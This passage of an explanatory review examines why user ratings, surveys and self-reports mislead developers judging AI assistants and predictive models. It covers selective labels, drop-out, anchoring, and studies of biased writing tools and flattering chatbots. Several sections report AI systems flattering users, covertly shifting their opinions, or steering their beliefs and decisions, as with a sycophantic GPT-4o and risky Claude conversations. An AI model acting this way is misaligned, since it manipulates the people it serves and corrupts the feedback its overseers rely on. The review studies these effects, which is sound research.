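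Past data from symptom checkers are similarly lopsided, which makes it much easier to test a less cautious version than a more cautious one. A developer can look up what happened to people whom the old version sent to hospital and the new one would keep at home, but knows much less about people whom the old version kept at home and the new one would send to hospital.

The symptom checker's developer has one advantage over the lender. An unrecorded heart attack still happened, and a later scan might find it, whereas an applicant who never received a loan has no repayment or default to discover.

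Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues partly get around the problem by using differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases more people, so the record includes more outcomes. Researchers can check which of those people the software would have detained, and whether it would have picked the right ones. A triage service could make a similar comparison if some of its nurses sent far more callers for an examination than others.

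A model trained on data with missing outcomes can also learn the opposite of the truth. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients who had all undergone catheterisation, which lets doctors examine the heart's arteries from the inside. The models learned to predict which of these patients would then receive a stent or bypass. They were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

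Among catheterised patients, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, they scored between 0.38 and 0.48 at predicting major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days, which is worse than guessing.

Schubert and colleagues explain this by how doctors choose whom to test. If a patient's ECG looks normal, doctors usually order catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterised patients, a normal-looking ECG may therefore go with serious disease, and a model can learn to treat it as a danger sign. The clearest reversal came from a model trained to detect unstable angina, which can leave an ECG normal. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth this model scored as lowest risk had a major event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored as highest risk.

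Part of the reversal may come from measuring a different outcome, because nobody knows which untested patients needed a stent. Some may have been too ill with another condition to undergo catheterisation. A model could correctly predict that such a patient would not get a stent, and the patient could still die a week later. But models trained to detect kinds of heart attack that usually show on an ECG scored between 0.68 and 0.71 in the same untested patients, which fits Schubert and colleagues' explanation.

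In their simulations, reweighting to adjust for differences in the information available to the model did not prevent the reversal. Using the true chance that each patient would be tested did prevent it, but in practice that chance depends partly on things the doctor noticed and nobody recorded.

Retraining on selective labels can reinforce a model's bad rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an invented example of a lender whose applicants would all repay. The lender's model approves a type of applicant that makes up 10% of the total and refuses the other 90%. The lender therefore sees repayments only from the approved type, and retraining on them pushes the model as far as its settings allow towards favouring that type. Complete data would have pushed it to the opposite end of its range. The selective labels have this effect even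 though no applicant changes their behaviour or gives a false report.

### Users who stop using an assistant

Developers of AI assistants depend more on the people who keep using them, because they usually have no hospital records to consult. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2023) studied how those people differ from those who leave. They used records from 2021 and 2022 of an older kind of assistant, which people mostly used for tasks like checking the weather or making a call.

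Reviewers judged whether the assistant had been helpful in one interaction from each of about 14,000 users. The researchers compared users who received an unhelpful reply with similar users who received a helpful one. About a day later, those who received the unhelpful reply were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have used the assistant again. The gap faded within about a week. The researchers did not assign unhelpful replies at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways they could not see.

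The researchers also followed new users over six months and scored their requests by perplexity, a measure of how unusual the wording is for its subject. "What is the weather" scores 3.3, while "How many inches of snow are we supposed to get" scores 20.4. The assistant failed on about 20% of high-perplexity requests and 7% of low-perplexity ones. In the first month, new users' requests had 30% higher perplexity than existing users' requests, but the difference gradually disappeared.

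Xiu and colleagues think this happened partly because some people learned to ask for what the assistant could handle, and partly because others gave up. People who dropped out had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. Some of that gap may exist because people who left early had made only their first, exploratory requests. Both adaptation and drop-out would raise the assistant's success rate even if the assistant had not improved.

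Drop-out can also inflate satisfaction surveys. Xiu and colleagues calculate that if 60% of users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to come back, a survey of active users will show 68% satisfaction. But the effect they measured after one unhelpful reply was only 3.2 points, which would raise the survey result to about 61%. People who have been dissatisfied for months are presumably much more likely to leave than people who had one bad reply, so the real bias may be larger, but the study doesn't show by how much.

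### Who rates an answer?

Most people who stay don't rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 programmers at Google used an internal coding assistant in spring 2025. The programmers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 0.6% of turns, and 2% of conversations contained at least one rating.

Nam and colleagues also used a language model to detect approval or annoyance in what the programmers typed next. It found one or the other in about 8% of turns, and annoyance was about seven times as common as approval. Programmers who sounded more negative in the first four weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the next four, though the correlation was weak (0.15). The sample left out anyone who made ten or fewer requests, so it probably missed people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up.

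Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, 3.9% of which contained feedback in the user's own messages, some of it as vague as "wrong". They also interviewed 16 regular users of AI assistants and identified four barriers to good feedback, including difficulty verifying an answer. Interface design also influences who responds. Frik and colleagues list hard-to-find feedback tools and unclear wording among the common faults of the products they reviewed.

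It isn't obvious whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. Of the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed for *Who's in Charge?*, 75.7% were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. If 90% of users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, 75% of ratings will be positive. The share will also be 75% if only half of users are satisfied but they are three times as likely to rate.

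Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to correct for this bias in a simulation. They took thousands of AI answers that GPT-4 had scored, about 62% of which counted as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating for a bad answer as for a good one. Only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive.

Morandi and Viswanathan then weighted each topic by its share of all conversations, much as Begg and Greenes weight groups of patients. This raised the estimate only to 38%, because within each topic unhappy users were still more likely to rate. A more elaborate model, which assumed that unhappy users are typically about two and a half times as likely to rate, gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. But when the simulated users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers, this model was off by 12.5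 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can get the assumption it needs from its own feedback data. But the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down in those data depends on both the quality of the answers and who chooses to rate. Claude gets about three thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, which could happen whether unhappy users are more or less likely to rate than happy ones. To find out which, the developer would need to hear from users who did not rate.

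## Does AI output change people's later opinions, memories and ratings?

People who rate a system have usually just seen its output, and sometimes the system has also suggested what they should think of that output. Film and music services do this most openly. They predict how many stars a user will give a film, show the user that prediction, and later ask for a rating on the same scale, so researchers can measure how far the prediction shifts the rating.

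### Star ratings that follow the prediction

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, ran early experiments of this kind on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Users re-rated films while the site showed predictions that the researchers had set one point above or below the user's earlier rating. Users rated consistently when they saw no prediction, but their new ratings tended to move towards an altered one. According to innovations report's *Good ratings gone bad* (2003), the altered predictions could turn a negative rating into a positive one, or the reverse. The predictions influenced ratings even though users expressed dissatisfaction with the inaccurate ones.

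Those users were recalling films they might have seen years earlier, and a vague memory is easy to influence. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) reports experiments in which people rated things they had just watched or read. In the first, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode. Beforehand, some read that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and others read a prediction of 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw 4.5 rated the episode 3.48 on average, compared with 3.22 for people who saw no number and 2.78 for people who saw 1.5.

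Other participants saw the number only after the episode had finished, and the gap was similar (3.43 against 2.88). The number can't have changed how funny they found the episode while watching, so it changed what they reported. Psychologists call this anchoring. In a classic demonstration, people's estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations moved towards a number from a wheel of fortune, which they knew was random.

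Adomavicius and colleagues also told some viewers that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. Among these viewers, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. In the abstract of the journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), the researchers take this as evidence that anchoring depends on how reliable people think the system is. That is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, a difference between 0.70 and 0.25 could easily arise by chance.

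In a second experiment, 197 people each watched a programme chosen by a working recommender. The recommender showed them either its real predicted rating or that rating raised or lowered by 1.5 points. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes next to predicted ratings that the researchers had altered by amounts from −1.5 to +1.5 points. Ratings of the jokes moved by about 0.35 points for every point of alteration, with no sign that small alterations had no effect.

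### How anchoring hides a system's errors

A simple model shows what this does to a developer who uses ratings to check predictions. Let T be the person's true opinion, D the displayed prediction, and a the weight that the display has in the reported rating R:

R = (1 − a)T + aD

The developer calculates the error as the gap between the rating and the prediction:

R − D = (1 − a)(T − D)

So the measured error is only (1 − a) times the true error. If the true opinion is 3, the displayed prediction is 4 and a is 0.3, the person reports 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. The prediction is wrong by 1.0, but the developer records an error of 0.7.

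If the developer then makes the displayed number larger and a rises to 0.5, the recorded error falls to 0.5, although the predictions are no better. Comparisons between systems can also go wrong. Suppose a rival algorithm, whose predictions nobody sees, predicts 2.1 for the same film. Its true error is 0.9, smaller than the displayed system's 1.0. But measured against the reported 3.3, the rival's error is 1.2 and the displayed system's is 0.7, so a developer who tests both on past ratings would keep the worse one.

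The developer never observes T, but can still estimate a by altering the display at random. The people who see a raised number have, on average, the same true opinions as those who see a lowered one, so any gap between their ratings comes from the display. Dividing the gap in ratings by the gap in displays gives a:

| Experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues | Gap between high and low displays | Gap between average ratings | Estimate of a |
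|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before | 3.0 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after | 3.0 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| TV programmes, working recommender | 3.0 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, working recommender | 3.0 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

In a later review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) report a shift of about 0.35 stars per star and describe the effect as robust across films, TV shows, songs and jokes. Its direction does seem robust, but they found a shift closer to 0.2 in their own early experiments with television, so a developer shouldn't assume that 0.35 applies to a different product.

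Individuals also vary a lot. Among the 61 people who read jokes, the correlation between the alteration and the rating ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. A developer who knows the average a can work backwards from R to T, which in the example gives (3.3 − 0.3 × 4) ÷ 0.7 = 3. But the same calculation would wrongly lower the rating to 3 for someone who ignored the display and honestly reported 3.3.

The model also implies that displaying an unaltered prediction should shrink the measured error, by 35% if the weight is 0.35. The fall in the published figures was smaller. The standard deviation of the gap between rating and prediction was 1.07 for jokes with no prediction on display and 0.97 for jokes with an unaltered one, a fall of about 9%. In the television experiment it did not fall (0.94 without a display and 0.96 with one). This is only a rough check, because the television groups were small and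 the two sets of jokes differed. But ratings also contain momentary noise, such as a person's mood or indecision between two half-stars, which the formula leaves out and a display may not reduce. A real service may therefore see a smaller drop than the one from 1.0 to 0.7 in the example.

### Prices, pictures and plain lists

Displayed predictions affect the prices people say they would pay as well as their star ratings, which they might shift simply because they have nothing to lose. In experiments described in the 2022 review, people named the price they would pay for digital songs. Raising the displayed prediction by one star increased that price by almost 20%, even when people had to listen to a sample first. They answered in cents, so they weren't just copying a number from the screen.

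The same researchers tried seven ways of displaying a prediction. None removed the bias, but when people answered with a number, graphical displays produced less bias than numerical ones. An average of other users' ratings influenced people about as much as a personal prediction, and showing both together had no more influence than showing either alone.

However, when Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a list of top recommendations without any ratings, they found no discernible effect on later ratings. Apparently a recommendation affects ratings only if people see a score with it. The results are therefore hard to apply to AI assistants, which normally don't predict how users will rate their answers. The closest equivalent might be an assistant that writes "this should fix the problem" just above the feedback button, but none of these experiments tested anything like that.

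### Writing with a biased assistant

Language models can influence opinions without displaying a score. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an autocomplete tool based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against social media. These participants could ignore the tool's suggestions, and they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

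People whose tool favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and people whose tool was critical were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some of this was convenience, since people who finished quickly moved furthest towards the tool's position, but people who spent four to six minutes on their posts also moved towards it.

Everyone then answered a survey without the tool. Among people who had written unaided, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable tool. The favourable tool shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, which statisticians usually call small effects. The shift in the posts was about 0.5, more than twice as large. A company that treated its users' AI-assisted writing as a record of their opinions would therefore get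 a more distorted picture than one that asked them afterwards, though the survey answers would be distorted too.

Most people did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched it, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said the tool's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Only 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second thought the tool had inspired or changed their argument, so asking users whether it had influenced them would have missed most of its influence.

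Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had believed before the task, because people who commit to an answer beforehand may stick to it. The tool had shifted those recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. If the recollections moved in the same direction as the current opinions, subtracting one from the other would have shown less than half of the real change. Callers to nurse lines may make the same kind of error when they say weeks later what they would have done without the call.

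It is less clear why writing with the tool changed opinions. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that its arguments simply persuaded people, partly because the posts leaned towards the tool's position from the first sentence rather than gradually. This is weak evidence, since accepting a suggestion in the first sentence would slant that sentence whether or not the writer was persuaded. They also consider the explanation that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written a defence of social media concludes that they like it.

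A larger follow-up supports the second explanation. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. It appeared in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics were more contentious this time, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Again, attitudes moved towards the tool's position and most participants were unaware of the bias.

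According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, biased AI suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, which fits the idea that composing the text matters. The researchers warned some participants, either before or after they wrote, that the tool was biased, but neither warning prevented the shift. A developer therefore can't assume that a notice such as "this assistant may be biased" will keep the assistant from influencing later survey answers.

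The researchers in both studies deliberately made their tools one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues expect most commercial models to be less clearly slanted, which should make the effect of a single session smaller. But they think their experiment understates how far even a weakly slanted model could shift opinions, because participants used the tool only once, while people use commercial models repeatedly.

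### Random "AI assessments" of people's values

Some AI output describes the user. A chatbot may tell someone that they seem to value security over money, and the person may answer later questions accordingly. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, using pairs of hypothetical patients who needed a kidney. In each pair, one patient would live longer after a transplant and the other had more dependent children. Participants read that an AI model had worked out which of these factors mattered to them. There was no model, and the researchers assigned the verdicts at random.

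In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read their verdict, and then made the same ten choices again in a different order. The verdict made no detectable difference. Chan and colleagues suspect that people had already settled on a rule during the first ten choices, so in the second study they gave the verdict before any choices. In the third study, they also attributed some of the verdicts to "expert psychologists".

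| What participants read | Choices favouring the longer-lived patient, study 2 (322 people) | Study 3 (369 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 45% | 40% |
| AI: "you care more about life expectancy" | 56% | 45% |
| AI: "you care more about dependents" | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: "you care more about life expectancy" | not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: "you care more about dependents" | not tested | 42% |

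Only the 60% differs significantly from the group without a verdict. The 56% in the second study narrowly misses significance (p = 0.056), and the 45% in the third is well short of it (p = 0.15). The verdict about dependents had no detectable effect, whoever it came from. In the second study, some people who received that verdict also had to say immediately whether they agreed with it. They favoured the longer-lived patient 49% of the time, slightly in the wrong direction.

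However, about seven in ten of the people who had to say whether they agreed with their verdict did agree. Those who disagreed went on to choose against it, but they may not have been reacting against the AI. Someone who already cares most about life expectancy will reject a claim that they care more about dependents, and will then choose the patient who would live longer.

So people can accept a false description of themselves and still choose much as they would have done without it. The psychologists' stronger effect may come from the word "expert" rather than from their being human. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now consult an AI assistant every day might give its verdict more weight.

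### Altered witness statements

Researchers can check a person's memory of a film against the film itself, but they have no such standard for opinions. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) made use of this in an experiment without AI. They showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. Each person then marked how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses". While the person was busy, an experimenter used hidden stickers to change three of the answers. A second experimenter then asked the person to explain their answers, including the altered ones.

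Most participants missed at least some of the changes to their answers and explained answers they had never given. On a second questionnaire about the film, most of those who had missed a change reported a memory that matched the altered answer. Among people whose answers to the same items had not been altered, only a small minority changed their account. The method resembles the experiments in which students accepted false scores for their own symptoms, but here the researchers knew the correct answer.

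As with summaries of symptoms, an AI assistant could accidentally cause a similar error if it got one detail of a witness's statement wrong and then asked the witness to expand on it. This is an inference from the sticker experiment, and an obvious error in a summary would be easier to catch than a mark moved along a line.

How often people accept altered answers depends heavily on the situation. Stille and colleagues describe a field study by Sagana and colleagues in which witnesses spoke briefly to two strangers and then picked them out from photographs. The witnesses accepted a switched photograph as their own choice in 41% of cases. In later experiments with filmed crimes, Sagana's group found that at most 6% of people accepted the switch. When other researchers altered people's answers about rules they had broken in their own lives, people accepted only about 10% of the changes.

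In an online study by Cochran and colleagues, 54% of the people who had missed a switch later picked a different suspect. Of those, 57% picked in line with the switch, or about 31% of everyone who missed it. Some witnesses would presumably have changed their minds anyway, so the switch may not have caused all of that 31%.

### Do the changes last?

Whether a change lasts hardly matters for ratings collected through a feedback button. When a user taps "helpful" ten seconds after reading an answer, the rating stays in the database even if the assistant's influence on them is gone by the evening. Duration matters more for follow-up surveys and for determining whether the assistant has really changed someone's mind.

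Nearly all the effects above were measured in a single session. People rated the sitcom and the jokes straight after watching or reading them, and the 2022 review notes that researchers have hardly studied whether the bias lasts a day, a week or a month. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in opinions about social media was probably temporary, but they didn't test this. They got a similar result when they repeated the experiment on another topic. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that they were then studying how long such effects last.

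The evidence on longer periods is mixed and comes mostly from studies without AI. Sagana and colleagues brought 37 witnesses back after 24 hours. Only two chose differently from the day before, and neither chose the face that the researchers had switched in. But hardly anyone had accepted a switched face on the first day, so there was little false memory to preserve. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Strandberg and colleagues in which false feedback about people's political views had an especially lasting effect if they had explained the position attributed to them. If that also holds for AI, an assistant that gets users to argue for a view may affect their survey answers weeks later more than one that only states it.

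A person's own prediction might also influence a later rating. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, which had asked members to guess how they would rate films they said they hadn't seen. In the 551 cases where the member entered a rating at least a day later, guesses and ratings correlated at 0.69. Members may have known their own taste, or they may have remembered the guess and stayed close to it.

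To separate the two, the researchers looked at films that members had rated years earlier, forgotten, and then reported as unseen. A guess can't influence a rating that already exists, yet the correlation was almost the same, at 0.67. This suggests that guessing had little effect on later ratings. The comparison isn't perfect, because the forgotten films were mostly old and widely rated, and some members may have faintly remembered whether they had liked them.

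## Do users' ratings and claims of benefit show whether an assistant helped them?

A developer can't tell from a thumbs-up alone whether advice helped, because people can like advice that harms them and dislike advice that would have helped. When users later say the advice helped, they have more experience to draw on, but they still have to guess what would have happened without it.

### Thumbs-up for risky conversations

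In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of how people use Claude, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might tell someone who fears persecution that a string of coincidences proves it, call a user's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message for the user to send word for word. The study measures the risk of distortion, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next or whether the advice suited them. Another copy of Claude rated the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard with so few levels.

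The researchers measured how common the risks are in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, and severe risks to values and actions were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. To find out what users thought of conversations with these risks, the researchers used a separate sample of rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025.

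Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than the overall average. This was true of all three risks, and the same pattern appeared in every subject area. So the result doesn't arise merely because people asking about their relationships rate more generously than programmers do.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't their own. The likely explanation is that users give lower ratings for harms they notice. Unlike someone who regrets sending a message, someone who still believes a conspiracy theory doesn't know that anything went wrong.

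That is plausible, but some of the difference comes from the method. The classifier often recognised a harmful action by the user's regret, and a user who comes back to tell Claude that they regret following its advice is already unhappy with it. It recognised an adopted belief partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. The flags therefore partly measure users' satisfaction, as the ratings do. A user who sent the message, regretted it and never returned to the conversation would not be counted as harmed, and any thumbs-up they had already given would still count in Claude's favour.

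The ratings also don't prove that users prefer risky answers to careful ones. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody rated a more careful version of it for comparison. People who have grown attached to Claude may hand over more of their decisions to it and also rate it more kindly, without either causing the other.

Sharma and colleagues suggest, alternatively, that some people may simply want to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. A person who dreads writing to their landlord may be glad to send whatever Claude drafts, and may still be glad a month later. The thumbs-up then accurately reflects what the user wanted, and the developer's only mistake is to treat it as evidence of how things turned out.

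The researchers also tested a preference model, the kind of model that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgment, and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers the preference model scored highest made the problem neither much better nor much worse. Anthropic had trained this model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It did not share the bias in the raw thumbs-up data, but it did not correct for it either. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

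### Flattering advice and warning labels

An experiment can show whether flattery itself raises ratings, which rating data can't do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (preprint 2025; *Science* 2026), Cheng and colleagues ran experiments comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one among people seeking advice about conflicts with others. Sycophancy made people trust the system more and rate its quality higher, but left them less willing to repair the relationship, according to the summary of the findings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

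The ratings went up while people's willingness to repair a relationship went down. A company that tested both versions and kept the one with the better ratings would have kept the flattering one, which is roughly what OpenAI suspects happened with its GPT-4o update in April 2025. However, willingness to repair a relationship is also a self-report, and the researchers did not check who later apologised. More apologising is also not always better, since some participants may have been in the right.

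If flattery inflates ratings, developers could try to correct for it by warning users. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was AI. The second group's warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third group's added that this harms relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner.

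The plain "this is AI" banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The table shows the effects of the two stronger warnings relative to no banner, in standard deviations.

| What people reported | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
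| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The paper's title claims slightly more than these numbers can support. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. The stronger label did not increase willingness to repair the relationship by that much, since its 95% confidence interval stops at 0.09. But the two warnings could still have meaningfully reduced people's belief that they were in the right, because the intervals for that effect extend to −0.19 and −0.20. The estimated drops in that belief, 0.08 and 0.09, are also not much smaller than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity, which was significant.

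The experiment also had no group with a non-sycophantic chatbot, so it can't show how much sycophancy influenced people without a label. It does show that none of the labels had a large effect on people's judgment of their own conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this may be because flattery influences people by making them feel understood, and the warnings did not reduce that feeling. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere.

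The result about trust may be the most useful one for a developer who relies on ratings. Everyone talked to the same model with the same instructions, so the fall in trust was mainly a reporting effect. The banner changed what people said about the chatbot, but the advice was as flattering as before. A company that added such a banner and saw its satisfaction scores fall might conclude that its latest model was worse. Removing the banner would probably restore the scores, but neither the fall nor the recovery would show whether the advice was good.

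### Following advice and feeling better

Ratings given right after a conversation don't capture what happens later. In a randomised trial, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, followed up with people two to three weeks after they had talked to GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The 2,302 participants were chosen to be representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

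About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up, so missing participants are a much smaller problem here than in the symptom checker studies. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said so, although the researchers had told everyone to treat the advice with caution.

Nobody checked whether participants who said they had followed the advice had done so. At the end of the first session, participants had said whether they intended to follow it, and some may have wanted their later answer to match. Others may have misremembered the advice, as many callers to the Swiss nurse line did, or counted something they were already doing. For example, someone who already walked to work could honestly say they had followed GPT-4o's advice to walk more.

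The control group's answers suggest that people readily say they followed a chatbot's advice. Their chatbot's only instruction was to stay on the subject of hobbies and interests, yet 59.5% of the group said they had followed its advice. Some had presumably picked up a real tip about gardening or guitar practice, but the control group's figure still makes the 76% for the advice sessions less striking. The gap of 16 percentage points is a better measure of what the advice sessions added, though an imperfect one, because the two groups received advice about different things.

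The advice sessions lowered people's well-being compared with the hobby conversations, but by the follow-up the two groups did not differ. A participant whose mood had improved in the meantime might sincerely have credited GPT-4o, even though people who had only talked about their hobbies were doing about as well.

The lack of a lasting benefit has several possible explanations. People may not have followed the advice as much as they said, or the advice may have been too modest to affect something as broad as well-being. The trial could also have missed a small effect, because only about one participant in nine was in the control group. One analysis compared 231 people in that group with 1,862 who had discussed a personal problem. By a rough calculation, a comparison between groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations either way, before adjusting for how people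 felt at the start.

The trial also shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Some participants got advice from a version of GPT-4o that had their survey answers and other details about them. Compared with people who got advice from the version without those details, they were slightly more likely to say they had followed it (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and reported higher well-being. A company that compared only these two versions could truthfully say that personalisation makes people feel better, but it would miss the finding that advice in general did people no more lasting good than talking about their hobbies.

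### Ratings that change with repeated use

Most people who ask an assistant for advice do so repeatedly, and their opinion of it may change as they get used to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned participants to a model that remembered the earlier conversations, one that had a summary of the participant's answers to a long personal questionnaire, or one with no personal information. After each session, participants answered questions about the model and about themselves.

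Akbulut and colleagues found that people's views of how competent and useful the model was, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. They could separate the two effects because they had a group without personalisation. Without such a group, a company that switches on a memory feature on Monday and sees different ratings by Friday might easily credit the feature, when the ratings could have changed in much the same way without it.

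The study had no group that rated the model without using it repeatedly, so the effect of repeated use is less certain. The topic of conversation also changed from day to day, and people may answer a questionnaire differently the fifth time they see it. The researchers excluded anyone who missed a session. People who got tired of the model's advice may have been more likely to drop out, though a completion bonus gave them a reason to stay.

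Personalisation had some effect on what people told the model and how receptive they were to its advice. Talking to an AI about relationships also affected how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice. This could make later claims of benefit harder to interpret, because someone who stops asking friends for advice has fewer chances to notice that a friend's advice would have been better.

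### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Time is much easier to measure than well-being, and there is no agreed amount of well-being that good advice should produce. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compared how much time programmers thought AI had saved them with how much time they had spent. The programmers were getting help with code rather than advice about life, but they had to judge what would have happened without the AI, as does someone who says "it saved me a trip to hospital".

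For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years and paid them $150 an hour to do their normal work. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmer could use AI on. Most used the code editor Cursor with early-2025 versions of Anthropic's Claude. After 246 tasks, the researchers asked the programmers how much AI had changed their working time.

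| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, predicting the result | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine learning experts, predicting the result | 38% shorter |
| The programmers, before starting their tasks | 24% shorter |
| The programmers, after finishing the study | 20% shorter |
| Recorded completion times | 19% longer |

The programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect, and weeks of experience hardly changed their minds. Their final answer of 20% is so close to their original forecast of 24% that some of them may have been repeating what they already believed instead of reporting what they had observed.

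The programmers could also choose not to use AI on the tasks where the researchers allowed it. In the screen recordings the researchers examined in detail, programmers used it on about five in six of those tasks. Presumably they would have used it less if they had known it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues list this over-optimism as a likely cause of the slowdown, along with AI's unreliability and the programmers' deep familiarity with their own code.

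The recorded times are not fully objective, because the programmers logged them themselves and knew which tasks they had done with AI. But the researchers could check some of the logs against screen recordings. Because the programmers believed that AI was helping, any bias in their logs would probably have made the AI tasks look shorter, hiding a slowdown rather than creating one.

The same people supplied both the 20% and the 19%. Their reports of how long each task took, compared across randomly assigned tasks, showed a slowdown, while their estimates of how much time AI had saved showed a speed-up. Reporting how long a task took involves only Y₁, but estimating the time saved also requires a guess about Y₀, the time the task would have taken without AI.

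It is possible to work out how far off that guess was. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A programmer who has just spent 119 minutes and believes that AI cut the time by 20% must think that the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes:

119 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 149

So the programmer overestimates the time needed without AI by about half. The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the times they later recorded (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it). They could therefore tell longer tasks from shorter ones, but they misjudged how AI affected the time a task took.

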